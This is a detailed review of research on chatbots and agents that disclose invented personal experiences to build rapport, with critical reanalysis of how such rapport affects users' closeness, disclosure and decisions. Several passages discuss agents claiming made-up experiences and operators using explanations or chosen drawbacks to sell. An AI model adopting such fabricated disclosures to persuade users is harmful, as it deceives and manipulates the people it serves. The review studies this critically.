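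| SARA and I established rapport | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.40 | None |
| I would watch the films | 3.20 | 3.05 | 3.65 | None |
| I would use SARA again | 2.75 | 2.65 | 3.55 | None |

Satisfaction was one point higher than with no explanation. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.0 within each group, so the effect size (d) is about 1.0, roughly four times the effect on attitude that Liang and colleagues found. The true effect is probably smaller, because with 20 people per type of explanation, only a difference of about 0.8 points or more could reach significance in the researchers' corrected test.

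The result for intention to watch is much less clear. Social explanations scored 0.45 points higher than no explanation (95% confidence interval roughly −0.25 to 1.15) and 0.60 points higher than preference-based explanations (about −0.10 to 1.30). They may therefore have made no difference to what people planned to watch, or a large one.

Personalising the films had a clearer effect. People who got personalised films rated their intention to watch about 1.5 points higher than those who got random ones. (The published average of 3.07 for personalised films must be a misprint for 4.07, the only value consistent with the other averages for that statement.) Personalisation also significantly raised ratings of rapport, from 2.67 to 3.27, while the type of explanation did not. So the influence may partly run the other way, with people feeling more rapport with an agent because it recommends films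 they like.

Pecune and colleagues conclude that an agent seems more convincing when it can give its "own" opinions and refer to personal experiences. But the largest gain was in ratings of whether the agent, SARA, gave enough details, and the social explanations often contained film facts that the other versions left out, so people may have liked having more information. A fairer test would have SARA give the same facts in every version and claim to have enjoyed the film in only one.

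SARA probably disclosed something about itself in every version. In the sample conversation, it mentioned watching a lot of Steven Spielberg films lately when it asked about directors. The versions were supposed to differ only in how SARA chose and explained its recommendations, so the other groups presumably heard the same line.

### Better ratings for random films

According to the abstract, social explanations can improve ratings "regardless of the intrinsic quality of the recommendations". If so, this would be a problem for users, because a good explanation helps people tell which recommendations suit them. An explanation that makes every film look a point better leaves people more satisfied but no better at choosing. Whoever runs the agent could also use such explanations to make any film more appealing, including one that a studio had paid to promote.

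A more innocent explanation is that a random film isn't necessarily a bad one, and learning its genre or plot may help someone see why they would enjoy it. Participants rated the recommendations without watching the films, so the ratings can't show whether social explanations led anyone to a worse choice.

The experiment is also too small to show that the benefit was the same for random and personalised films. The researchers rely on a non-significant test of whether the effect of explanations differed between the two (p = 0.80), and they do not report the averages for the six groups. With 10 people per group, this test could miss a big difference. For example, if social explanations raised satisfaction by 1.6 points for personalised films and only 0.4 for random ones, the average gain would still be one point, but the difference between the two gains would fall just short of significance.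 The researchers would have needed nearly 130 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a gain of 1.0 points for personalised films and 0.5 for random ones.

Another problem is that SARA did not store preferences in the random version, so it's unclear what a preference-based explanation could have referred to. If it named an actor the user had never mentioned, the user may well have taken it for a mistake. That would have lowered the average for preference-based explanations and made social ones look better by comparison. Comparing social explanations with no explanation avoids this problem.

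### Wanting to use the agent again

SeoYoung Lee and Junho Choi had already tested a film-recommendation agent that used self-disclosure and reciprocity, in *Enhancing user experience with conversational agent for movie recommendation* (2017). Pecune and colleagues report that these strategies significantly increased users' satisfaction and their intention to seek further recommendations. Intending to use the agent again differs from intending to watch what it recommends, since someone can enjoy talking about films with a chatbot and still pick films from reviews.

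The two experiments don't really conflict, although Pecune and colleagues present their result as different because they found no significant effect on willingness to use SARA again. Social explanations raised that rating by 0.8 points over no explanation, and the published figures imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the effect of explanation type.

*Effects of self-disclosure in conversational agents* (Lee, Choi and Choi, 2019) later found that the effect of disclosure depends on the kind of conversation. Agents that disclosed something about themselves were rated higher than those that did not for trust, usefulness and intention to use in social conversations, but lower in task-oriented ones. Recommending a film could count as either, so an agent's anecdotes may seem a waste of time to a user who wants a title quickly but be welcome to one who enjoys talking about films.

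Pecune also worked on *A Socially-Aware Conversational Recommender System for Personalized Recipe Recommendations* (2020), which describes Cora, a recipe agent that either made conversation to build rapport or went straight to the point. The rapport-building version improved people's opinions of both the conversation and the system. The abstract also lists intention to cook the recipes as an outcome but reports no improvement in it.

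### Opinions that admit a drawback

Some of the opinions in the telephone calls were mixed, such as praise for the actors but not the plot. Admitting a drawback can make a speaker seem more honest, and Schwede, Meyer and colleagues tested whether this is also true of chatbots in *Can Chatbots Be Persuasive?* (2023). Each of their 288 participants looked at a screenshot of a chatbot recommending headphones. The chatbot either listed only good features or added one drawback, and its style was warm, competent or neutral. The warm style consisted of friendly and helpful phrases, so the study did not test self-disclosure.

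Adding the drawback did little for the neutral chatbot. It made the chatbot more persuasive when the style was warm, and the message more persuasive when the style was competent. According to the published coefficients, it raised purchase intention on a seven-point scale by a total of about 0.9 points for the warm chatbot, 0.8 for the competent one and 0.1 for the neutral one. The paper reports no significance test for these totals.

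They do report tests of the indirect effects, in which the drawback makes the chatbot or its message more persuasive, which in turn raises purchase intention. Both effects were significant, but their confidence intervals seem to be swapped. For the warm chatbot, the two steps multiply to about 0.45 (1.103 × 0.406), which is outside the interval given for it (0.044 to 0.316) but inside the one given for the competent chatbot. A bigger problem is that participants rated persuasiveness and purchase intention in the same questionnaire, so people who already liked the headphones may have rated the chatbot as more credible for that reason. Participants also didn't have to spend any money.

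The experiment also shows how a company could use honesty as a sales technique. Schwede and colleagues chose a drawback that buyers would not care much about. Participants rated its importance at 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the good features. When a friend volunteers a drawback, it suggests that the friend would also mention a serious one, but we can't infer this about a chatbot whose operator picked the drawback in advance.

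### Language models as recommenders

Mauro, Di Bratto and colleagues (2025) note in *Strategic Conversations* that current chatbots often claim to have "watched" a film they recommend. They collected 81 film conversations with ChatGPT or Gemini, mostly from students in Catania, and classified the chatbots' remarks using an extended version of the categories from *INSPIRED*. ChatGPT did more to build rapport early in the conversation, for example by encouraging users and confirming their preferences, while Gemini was more direct and gave more reasons for its suggestions.

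ChatGPT's users were more willing to use the chatbot again than Gemini's (3.90 out of 5 versus 3.38), but Gemini's users were slightly more inclined to watch the films (3.83 versus 3.66). This is consistent with the idea that rapport affects people's willingness to use a chatbot more than their willingness to follow its recommendations. The evidence is weak because the two products differ in many ways, only about 40 people used each, and Mauro and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. They suggest that people may have favoured ChatGPT because they knew it better. They also did not vary whether a chatbot gave an opinion or claimed an experience.

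A chatbot can also give a convincing explanation for a poorly chosen film. In *Large Language Models as Conversational Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), 160 active users tried film recommendations from language models. The models explained their suggestions well but did worse on personalisation, variety and trust. Those models are now old, and newer ones may choose better, but a good explanation still doesn't mean that the film suits the user.

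People also care where a recommendation comes from. In *Don't Take It Personally*, Laban and Araujo (2022) had 266 people answer questions about their favourite cuisine, budget and location before getting restaurant recommendations. Some used a chatbot called Emma, which spoke in the first person, and others used an ordinary website. The system told some people that the recommendations were based on their answers, and told others that they were based on their online behaviour and social media data. People said they were more willing to follow the recommendations when given the first explanation, especially if they had used Emma. Emma had no invented past, so a human name and a first-person voice were enough to change how people reacted to the explanation.

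A language model's opinion can be better evidence than SARA's. The model was trained on many reviews, so if it calls one film excellent and another mediocre, the difference may reflect what viewers thought. That is useful to a user as long as the model doesn't praise everything it recommends. Claiming to have watched the film adds nothing, because "many viewers loved the ending" gives the user the same information without a made-up experience.

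## How a chatbot's disclosure creates closeness and draws out the user

When a chatbot says it loved a film, a user may take that as a reason to watch it. The claim can also persuade by making the user feel closer to the chatbot, and this closeness is supposed to grow as the two open up to each other. But closeness and openness don't always go together. Some machines have drawn people out but also made people like them less, and others have made people feel closer without giving them any way to disclose anything.

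### From processor speeds to personal histories

In *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), a computer told people something about itself before asking each personal question. In one example, quoted in *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026), the computer said that it could run at 266 MHz but that most people never needed such speed, so it "rarely gets used to its full potential". It then asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?" People revealed more to this computer than to one that only asked the questions.

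Park, in *Effects of Self-disclosing Agents*, objects that the computer called itself "this computer", so people may have felt that someone else was describing the machine to them. Park adds that the technical details it disclosed, such as its processor speed, had no equivalent in a person's life and kept reminding people that it had no self to disclose.

Such prefaces may also work for reasons other than reciprocity. Themistocleous and colleagues gave 1,276 people one of 27 versions of an online questionnaire that asked about subjects such as drug use and sexual preferences. People disclosed more when a statement before the question justified asking it. Justification can't explain Moon's result, because mentioning a processor speed doesn't justify a question about disappointment. But when a chatbot's disclosure also makes clear why it is asking, the user may be responding to that explanation.

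Later researchers asked whether people would confide in a machine as readily as in a person. In a 2018 experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner, some participants believed they were chatting with a chatbot and others with a person. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* reports that both groups disclosed equally and felt the same immediate benefits. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, 98 people took part, and the benefits came more from disclosing feelings than facts. *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, also found no difference in how intimate people considered their own disclosures to a chatbot and to a human. These experiments examined users' disclosures, so they don't show what effect a chatbot's own disclosures have.

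*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) reports a four-week study of three chatbots that disclosed a lot, a little or nothing about themselves. Part of the study had appeared in 2020 as *"I Hear You, I Feel You"*. Disclosure by the chatbot led users to disclose more deeply throughout the study and increased their enjoyment and sense of intimacy. Users' disclosures to the chatbot stayed just as deep after they had shared their answers with a mental health professional. This is the best evidence that closeness and reciprocity can grow together over weeks, whereas most other experiments consist of one short session.

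### Getting close to a partner who isn't there

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) compared how close people felt after reading personal answers from an AI or from another person. The researchers recruited 492 students, mainly through German universities, for a typed version of the Fast Friends Procedure. Psychologists designed this exercise to make strangers feel close quickly by having them take turns answering increasingly personal questions. In this version, participants answered each question and then read their partner's answer to it.

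The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance. They collected human answers from 20 students in a laboratory and used those of six. For the AI answers, they asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six students and reply as each of them. The prompt didn't ask for openness or emotion. Random pauses of 3 to 10 seconds made the exchange seem live.

Participants first read the partner's name, age, home town and field of study. They rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. They then went through either eight deep-talk questions, on subjects such as their most treasured memory, or eight small-talk questions, and rated their closeness again.

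In the first of two studies, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. After deep talk, those who had read PaLM 2's answers rated their closeness at an average of 4.48, against 3.85 for those who had read students' answers (p = 0.028, d about 0.36). After small talk, closeness was higher with the students' answers, but not significantly. Overall, deep talk did not bring people closer than small talk (4.17 against 4.06), although social penetration theory predicts that it should.

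The AI's advantage may be smaller than it appears from these figures. Kleinert and colleagues based their main comparison on the final ratings, as they had planned before collecting the data. But they also report how much closeness rose in each group, and subtracting that rise from the final rating gives each group's approximate starting point.

| Conversation | Who wrote the answers | Start | End | Rise |
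|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep talk | PaLM 2 | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |
| Deep talk | Students | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
| Small talk | PaLM 2 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Small talk | Students | 3.20 | 4.33 | 1.13 |

The two deep-talk groups were treated the same way up to their first rating. Both believed they had a human partner, and both had read basic facts about the same AI-written characters. Yet the group that was about to read PaLM 2's answers already felt 0.37 points closer, probably by chance. That early difference makes up more than half of the final gap of 0.63 points.

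Closeness rose by only 0.26 points more with PaLM 2's deep-talk answers than with the students' answers, and the published statistics imply a p-value of about 0.17 for that difference. Kleinert and colleagues preferred to compare final ratings because first impressions and the partner's label already affect the starting ratings. That is a good reason when comparing labels, but it doesn't apply to two groups that had seen the same label and the same kind of facts. The data are public, so anyone can check whether PaLM 2's advantage remains after adjusting for the starting ratings.

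When the researchers tested deep talk and small talk together, closeness rose practically as much with AI answers as with human ones. The safer conclusion is that PaLM 2 brought people about as close as real students did, even though it is an old model and wrote all its answers in advance.

### Was it the disclosure?

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to greater self-disclosure. They measured disclosure with a program that calculates the share of words referring to the self, emotions and social life. PaLM 2's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 on average and the students' answers 32.3. Participants also felt closer to partners with higher scores. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in disclosure could account for about 6% of the variation in closeness.

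This is weak evidence that disclosure caused the closeness. A word count is a crude measure of how much someone reveals, since "I love my friends" would score very high and "The tumour came back in March" close to zero. The researchers also didn't randomize the level of disclosure. PaLM 2's answers may have been more fluent or cheerful than the students', and either could have made people feel closer.

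The 164 people in the deep-talk groups read only 12 sets of answers between them. More readers would have allowed a more precise measure of each set's appeal, but wouldn't have shown which feature made a set appealing. The correlation between disclosure score and closeness was 0.24. It would have been about 0.14 if a high disclosure score had merely identified the answers that PaLM 2 wrote. The difference favours the researchers' explanation because it suggests that people also felt closer to the more disclosing partners within each source, but with six partners per source this could easily be a coincidence.

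The evidence on reciprocity is no stronger. Participants disclosed slightly more in their own answers when they read PaLM 2's answers (scores of 34.8 against 33.3, p = 0.049), and they tended to disclose more to partners who disclosed more (correlation 0.18). Liang and colleagues found similarly small effects with their film chatbot. But participants who disclosed more did not feel significantly closer to their partner (correlation 0.12, p = 0.14). Kleinert and colleagues write in their discussion that these participants did feel closer, which contradicts their results.

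Using prewritten answers made the experiment less like a real conversation with a chatbot, but it meant the partner could not respond to anything a participant wrote, so sympathy can't explain why people felt closer. Answering personal questions might itself explain part of the closeness. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no group that answered the questions without reading a partner's replies. A current model could write more convincing answers than PaLM 2 and respond to what the user had just revealed.

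The researchers also tried to measure trust through behaviour, using a game in which participants could entrust real money to their partner. But 47% handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the measure.

### What the AI label changes

In the second study, another 170 students did the deep-talk exercise after the researchers told them their partner was an AI. About half of them actually read answers by human students. Kleinert and colleagues compared the new participants with the deep-talk groups from the first study, who believed their partner was human.

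The AI label lowered the final closeness rating from 4.17 to 3.72 (d of about 0.25). Closeness still rose by 1.03 points during the exercise, compared with 1.21 under the human label, so more than half of the final gap existed before the deep talk began. The label seems to have made people start out more distant, but to have made little difference to how much closeness the exchange added.

Participants also wrote less when they thought they had an AI partner (182 words versus 198), although the share of disclosing words was the same. Kleinert and colleagues take the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation. People who wrote more also felt closer. Writing more may increase closeness, or people may write more to a partner they already like.

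According to the paper's full title, the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this, since AI and human answers both averaged about 3.7 when labelled as AI. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), so the data don't support the word "only".

PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people disclosed somewhat more to a chatbot introduced as human, even though they could tell it wasn't. But the researcher quoted in the article says people judge a human-like chatbot as less friendly or trustworthy when it falls short of their social expectations.

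### Assigning the depth of disclosure at random

In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) randomly varied how much a scripted AI counsellor called Cure disclosed to 193 Korean students. Cure discussed academic stress, relationships and time management, and the students replied by clicking prewritten answers. The picture next to Cure's messages was a faceless robot for some students and a photograph of a woman for the others.

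Cure gave the same information at each level of disclosure but attributed it differently. The last two columns show the average intimacy rating on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Disclosure | Sample line | Robot picture | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "people report struggling to move forward because of high expectations" | 3.25 | 2.90 |
| Low | "Among the students I have counseled, many struggled to move forward" | 4.21 | 3.35 |
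| High | "I have also felt held back by high expectations" | 3.45 | 4.11 |

With the photograph, the deepest disclosure raised intimacy by 1.2 points over no disclosure. With the robot picture, stories about other students raised it by about a point, but a first-person confession barely raised it. Trust in Cure's competence followed a similar pattern, though with the robot picture no two levels of disclosure differed significantly.

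Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to what people expect of machines. People believe that a machine can plan and calculate, but regard feeling as something that only living beings do. A robot's claim to have felt overwhelmed conflicts with that belief, while the same claim next to a human face does not. Inappropriateness is an unlikely explanation, because the students didn't consider the robot's confessions inappropriate.

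The result for the robot picture is less secure than the one for the photograph. The researchers removed 21 people, all from the group with the robot picture and low disclosure, which left 31 in that group. They did so because many responses there had arrived within a short time and those participants differed from the rest of the sample even before the chat. But this group produced the peak, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. Cure's disclosures at the low level were also about other people's feelings instead of its own, as well as being less deep than those at the high level. Confessions may therefore have done worse with the robot picture because the feelings were Cure's own, not because they were deeper.

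All the students saw a picture when they used Cure, but many people know chatbots only as a text window. It is unclear whether a first-person confession without a picture would work, as it did with the photograph, or fail, as it did with the robot.

The students could only click on prepared replies, so they couldn't disclose anything in their own words. Closeness therefore doesn't depend on the user disclosing something in return. Park found the opposite combination about two decades ago, when an on-screen agent called Clora drew people out but became less likeable by doing so. Clora, which had a female avatar, talked to 100 students in Seoul about either harmless subjects, such as films and web surfing, or painful ones. In one message it confessed that it had forgotten to hand in a friend's documents, which made the friend miss a competition, and had lied about the reason.

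The students wrote about more personal things after the intimate messages. Two coders rated the depth of their replies at about 4.6 out of 7, compared with 4.0 after the harmless messages. Judged by how much users revealed, the confessions succeeded, but the students liked and trusted the confessing Clora less. They also expected it to have less influence on them in future (about 2.7 out of 5 against 3.1, a d of roughly 0.8). Park used the influence scale to measure expected closeness, but it is even more relevant to persuasion.

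Park also varied how much Clora wrote. Longer messages drew longer replies but did not affect how much people liked or trusted the chatbot. This suggests that people partly match the length and depth of what they have just read, as they would in any conversation, whether or not they feel close to the other party.

Clora's confessions backfired while Cure's worked, but both chatbots looked human, so a clash between a machine's appearance and its claims can't easily explain the difference. The content of the confessions may matter more. Cure mentioned a difficulty that many students share and that the conversation was already about, whereas Clora admitted to lying to a friend, which would put people off in a human stranger too. A link to the user's own situation also seemed to matter in the career-advice experiment by Oh and colleagues.

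### Being answered

A chatbot can also create closeness through how it responds to what the user discloses. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 163 people chatted freely for eight minutes with a chatbot that was instructed to be warm and empathetic, instructed to be factual, or left at its default setting. People felt closer to the warm version than to the other two. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, adds that the default version did about as well as the factual one.

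The second experiment, with 158 participants, also varied the questions. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deep ones adapted from the Fast Friends Procedure, in a warm or a factual style. The warm style again made people feel closer to the chatbot. Deep questions increased closeness only indirectly, by leading people to disclose more. People who disclosed more found the chatbot more understanding and caring, and those who found it more understanding felt closer to it.

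This fits the finding by Kleinert and colleagues that deep talk brought people no closer overall than small talk. Their partners' answers were written in advance, so when a participant revealed something painful, the partner could not respond to it. But Telari and colleagues controlled only the style and the questions. People who already liked the chatbot may have both disclosed more and found it more understanding, so the roles of disclosure and perceived understanding are less certain than the effect of the warm style.

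Whether a chatbot responds warmly may also explain why the same disclosure helps in one conversation and hurts in another. Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, studied people who were worried about something. Disclosing a similar experience helped calm them when the partner, whether a person or a chatbot, also offered support. A chatbot that disclosed without offering support reduced stress less than one that the paper describes as not responding to people's stress at all. A remark like "I had a hard week too" can show understanding when it comes with concern for the user, but otherwise it changes the subject to the chatbot.

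Park describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005) found that people preferred an agent that expressed feelings about their situation to one that expressed feelings about its own. Jang and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a chatbot that answered users' painful experiences with deep disclosures of its own. The chatbot failed to create intimacy, and its human-like emotions unsettled some users. Shan likewise suggests that users may have found the emotional chatbot in the role-play experiment inauthentic.

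A machine can draw people out by talking about them instead of itself. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Better Data from AI Users*, put prototype smart speakers in children's homes. Some of the speakers' remarks presented what their sensors had detected as their own experience, and others were about what the child might be thinking or feeling. Both kinds got children to disclose more, so a designer who wants users to open up doesn't need to give the machine a made-up past.

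## Whether rapport changes what people decide and do

A person can feel close to a chatbot and still ignore its recommendations, so researchers have to observe people's choices to find out whether closeness affects behaviour. Few have managed to do this. Kleinert and colleagues, for example, had to drop their money game. Most of the older evidence comes from robots and animated characters whose lines a human operator selected. The experiments with language models are recent, and none varies self-disclosure alone.

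### Counting how far someone moves

Studies in this field usually measure influence with a ranking task. Participants imagine they have crashed on the moon and rank ten items by how much each would help the crew survive. They then talk with a robot or other agent that argues for a different order, and rank the items again. The measure of influence is how far their ranking moves towards the agent's.

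The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite order, known as the Kendall distance. Suppose there are only four items, and the agent ranks them oxygen, water, map, rope. A participant starts with rope, water, oxygen, map, and after the conversation switches to water, oxygen, rope, map. Four items make six pairs:

| Pair | Agent ranks higher | Participant before | Participant after |
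|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, water | Oxygen | Water (opposite) | Water (opposite) |
| Oxygen, map | Oxygen | Oxygen | Oxygen |
| Oxygen, rope | Oxygen | Rope (opposite) | Oxygen |
| Water, map | Water | Water | Water |
| Water, rope | Water | Rope (opposite) | Water |
| Map, rope | Map | Rope (opposite) | Rope (opposite) |
| Distance | | 4 | 2 |

influence = distance before − distance after = 4 − 2 = 2

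Ten items make 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), so influence can range from −45 to 45. A negative score means the participant moved away from the agent's ranking.

This measure records a changed decision, which is better evidence than a participant's opinion of how persuasive the agent was. But the decision is hypothetical, and changing it has no consequences for the participant. People who agree with the agent from the start can't move much closer to its ranking, so researchers have to adjust for initial agreement. The score also doesn't distinguish the effect of rapport from the effect of the agent's reasons for its ranking, which may account for most of the change. To isolate the effect of rapport, researchers have to compare people who heard the same arguments with and without a friendly conversation first.

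### Making friends with a robot

A friendly conversation seems to help people influence one another. In *Listen to My Body: Does Making Friends Help Influence People?*, Artstein, Traum and colleagues (2017) cite an experiment in which a short ice-breaker, with questions as simple as "where do you live?", increased both rapport and influence within human teams. They wanted to know whether machines could build rapport and influence in the same way.

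The 40 participants each interacted with two agents. Niki was a small humanoid robot, and Julie was an animated woman who appeared only as a voice and a still picture during the ranking tasks. Each participant first did a survival task with one agent. The other agent then led an ice-breaker, asking seven questions about subjects such as music and travel and telling short anecdotes about itself. The participant did a second survival task with that agent. Finally, both agents joined a discussion about which works of art to save from a burning museum.

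In the survival tasks, participants moved further towards the familiar agent than towards the unfamiliar one (p < 0.006). But the familiar agent always came second, when participants had already practised the task once, and that practice may have made them more willing to revise a ranking. Artstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of familiarity and order.

The art task avoids most of this problem because participants discussed the same works with both agents at once, and each agent defended its own ranking. The researchers found no effect of familiarity in this task, so the comparison with the fewest alternative explanations does not support the idea that rapport makes an agent more persuasive. However, people may hold their taste in art more firmly than their views on lunar survival, and 40 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect.

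Consistent with this, participants who felt more rapport with an agent did not move further towards its ranking, although with one observation per person only a correlation above about 0.3 would have been significant. Participants also felt more rapport with Niki than with Julie and considered Niki more persuasive, and three quarters would have chosen Niki for another conversation, but the two agents' actual influence did not differ significantly. Participants' impressions of persuasiveness were therefore a poor guide to actual influence, which is a reason for caution about the many chatbot experiments that measure only those impressions.

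### An ice-breaker followed by mistakes

In *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-building Dialogue in Social Agents*, Lucas, Boberg and colleagues (2018) fixed the problem with order. They analysed data from 198 people in the United States and Japan, who all did the lunar task and then the art task with the same type of robot as Niki. Between the tasks, some participants swapped personal stories with the robot about things like favourite music and holidays. The others answered the same questions from a recorded voice and heard no stories in return.

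The robot also made mistakes in the art task for some participants. About once in every two utterances, it asked them to repeat themselves, answered a question they hadn't asked, or didn't answer.

The researchers measured how much the robot's influence rose from the first task to the second, adjusting for how far each participant had agreed with the robot beforehand. The ice-breaker had no significant overall effect on this increase. It also had no significant effect on rapport, so the result is little evidence of what rapport does once it exists. It does suggest that exchanging personal stories for a few minutes does not reliably build rapport or influence.

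The mistakes are more informative because they did change rapport. The published test statistics imply that they lowered the change in rapport by about one standard deviation (p < 0.001). The loss of influence was much smaller and less certain, at about 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.058). Lost rapport may explain only part of that drop, since a robot that can't follow the conversation also seems less competent and argues less well. Lucas and colleagues mention another experiment in which errors made a robot seem less reliable and trustworthy but did not affect whether people complied with its requests.

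The study drew attention because the ice-breaker seemed to have opposite effects in the two countries. Among Americans, the robot's mistakes reduced its influence only if it had first held the ice-breaker, while among Japanese participants they did so only if it hadn't.

Lucas and colleagues explain the American pattern as a contrast effect. The ice-breaker extended the period in which the robot worked well, so its sudden failure stood out more. Earlier research supports this idea. People rated an automated aid that dropped from 100% to 80% reliability lower than one that had been 80% reliable all along. The researchers suggest that the Japanese pattern arose because a robot that skipped the ice-breaker disappointed people who expect to get acquainted before doing business.

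These explanations rest on weak evidence. The interaction between country, ice-breaker and errors had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and each of the eight groups had only about 25 people. Disappointed expectations could also have explained the opposite pattern. The samples differed in more than culture, since the Americans came from the classified-ads site Craigslist and the Japanese from a professional recruiting service. The Japanese participants also felt less rapport with the robot and moved less towards its ranking from the first task onwards.

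The American half reuses some of the data from the team's earlier paper, *Getting to Know Each Other* (2018), so it is not an independent confirmation of the backfire effect either. In another group in that experiment, the robot made its mistakes in the first task, and the friendly conversation helped it recover and increased its later influence. If both results are right, friendly talk can repair a bad start but makes a later failure more damaging.

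It is unclear how far this applies to current chatbots. The robot's mistakes were obvious because it ignored questions or answered the wrong ones. A language model is more likely to state something false fluently, and a user who doesn't notice the mistake has no reason to be disappointed.

### Small talk about flats

*Relational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2001) tested whether small talk could make people pay more for a flat, a more practical measure than how they rank lunar supplies. An animated estate agent called Rea, shown life-sized on a screen, interviewed 18 people, mostly students, about where they wanted to live. One version of Rea went straight to the questions, while the other mixed in small talk, including invented details about her own life such as "I got so exhausted at the last sponsor meeting".

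Rea then showed each person a flat that cost 50% more than they had said they could afford, and told them the price was negotiable. Afterwards, each person stated in a questionnaire how much they would pay. The researchers calculated what percentage of the gap between the person's budget and the asking price this amount covered. Someone with a budget of $1,000 a month would see a flat for $1,500, and an offer of $1,200 would count as 40%.

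Small talk had no significant effect on what people would pay. Extroverts trusted the businesslike Rea less than introverts did, and small talk raised their trust to about the introverts' level. It made almost no difference to introverts' trust. People who often took the initiative in the conversation found the chatty Rea more engaging, while passive people preferred the businesslike one. Averaging over all users could hide these differences.

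Bickmore and Cassell had reason to expect an effect on price, because Moon had reported that people were more likely to buy a product from a computer that exchanged disclosures with them. But their experiment had only nine people per version, far too few to settle the matter. A difference in price would have had to be about one standard deviation to reach significance. Participants also gave the amounts on a questionnaire and did not sign leases, so the amounts measure intention.

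### Accepting an introduction

Before it recommended films, the animated character SARA suggested sessions to attend and people to meet at a large conference for business and political leaders. Attendees had to make real decisions. If they accepted a suggestion, SARA sent them a reminder about the session or a message introducing them to the other person. Pecune, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Field Trial Analysis of Socially Aware Robot Assistant*, analysed 69 of these conversations, which contained 203 recommendations. Trained observers rated the rapport in each 30-second clip of the videos.

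Attendees who had higher rapport with SARA did not accept significantly more recommendations. This is weak evidence that rapport has no effect, because rapport hardly varied. The conversations lasted about five minutes, and the average ratings mostly fell within about half a point of 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Pecune and colleagues suspect that SARA never got past the politeness that public figures show to strangers.

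The type of offer seems to have mattered more. Attendees accepted reminders for 49% of the recommended sessions but introductions to only 23% of the recommended people. An introduction, unlike a reminder, involves someone else, which creates an obligation and a chance of embarrassment. Invited attendees accepted reminders for 60% of sessions, compared with 37% among spouses, staff and journalists, who had less need of them. The trial had no version of SARA without rapport-building, so it can't show whether the friendly manner raised all these rates.

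### When trust predicts a choice but doesn't change it

Even a clear correlation between rapport and acceptance would not have shown that rapport caused acceptance. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) illustrates the problem with a donation experiment that varied the personality a chatbot expressed through its language. This changed how people saw the chatbot and how they felt, but not their decisions about donating. Yet perceived trust and competence, along with empathy, did predict those decisions.

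The two findings are compatible. Generous people may give chatbots kinder ratings, in which case a more trustworthy manner would improve the ratings without bringing in more money. Or trust may influence donations, but the different personalities may have changed it too little to matter. Either way, showing that trusting users comply more often doesn't show that a company can increase compliance by making its chatbot seem trustworthy.

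### Bonding with someone else in the conversation

Rapport might also work through a third party. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan talk to a chatbot that argued for healthier eating. In three of the four groups, a second chatbot called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Yuu expressed scepticism at first, then either switched to agreeing halfway through or remained sceptical. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

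Two of the groups first had a short ice-breaker with Yuu, who used self-disclosure, empathy and questions to make a good impression. The persuading chatbot took no part, so this experiment tests whether people follow a companion they have just met, not whether they give in to a persuader they feel close to.

When Yuu was persuaded, people who had done the ice-breaker changed their answers about eating habits by 0.43 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't (p < 0.01). They did not find the persuader any more persuasive, so, unlike the participants who overrated Niki, they seem to have changed their answers without giving the persuader extra credit.

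The comparison with a persuader working alone is less impressive. The published differences between groups allow the following estimates:

| Yuu's role | Change compared with the persuader alone |
|---|---|
| Came round, after an ice-breaker | +0.27 |
| Came round, no ice-breaker | −0.16 |
| Stayed unconvinced, after an ice-breaker | −0.36 |

Only the last of these differences was significant. A friendly companion who agreed may therefore have added nothing to plain persuasion, while one who remained unconvinced clearly reduced it. Sasaki and Inaba didn't test an unconvinced Yuu without an ice-breaker, so it isn't known whether getting to know the sceptic makes people resist more.

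People in the ice-breaker groups had also already spent five exchanges discussing exercise, sleep or cleaning, whichever habit they had rated worst. Talking about how they live could by itself make them more inclined to eat better, regardless of the rapport it built.

The researchers asked participants how they usually ate before the conversation, but how they would like to eat after it. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so part of the "attitude change" would appear without any persuasion. This affects all the groups alike, so comparisons between them remain valid, but the second question measures a wish, or at most an intention. Sasaki and Inaba call it an indicator closer to behaviour, though they acknowledge that they did not measure lasting changes in behaviour.

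### Five days of advice

A short ice-breaker may be too little to change what people decide. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people who discussed their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another's received a profile based on a long survey each participant had completed. A third group's model received no background information about them.

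People felt closer to the model with each session, by about 0.6 points in total between the first day and the last. They also said they were more willing to take its advice. But closeness grew at the same rate in all three groups, including the one whose model kept no memory from one day to the next, so repeated contact was enough to increase it.

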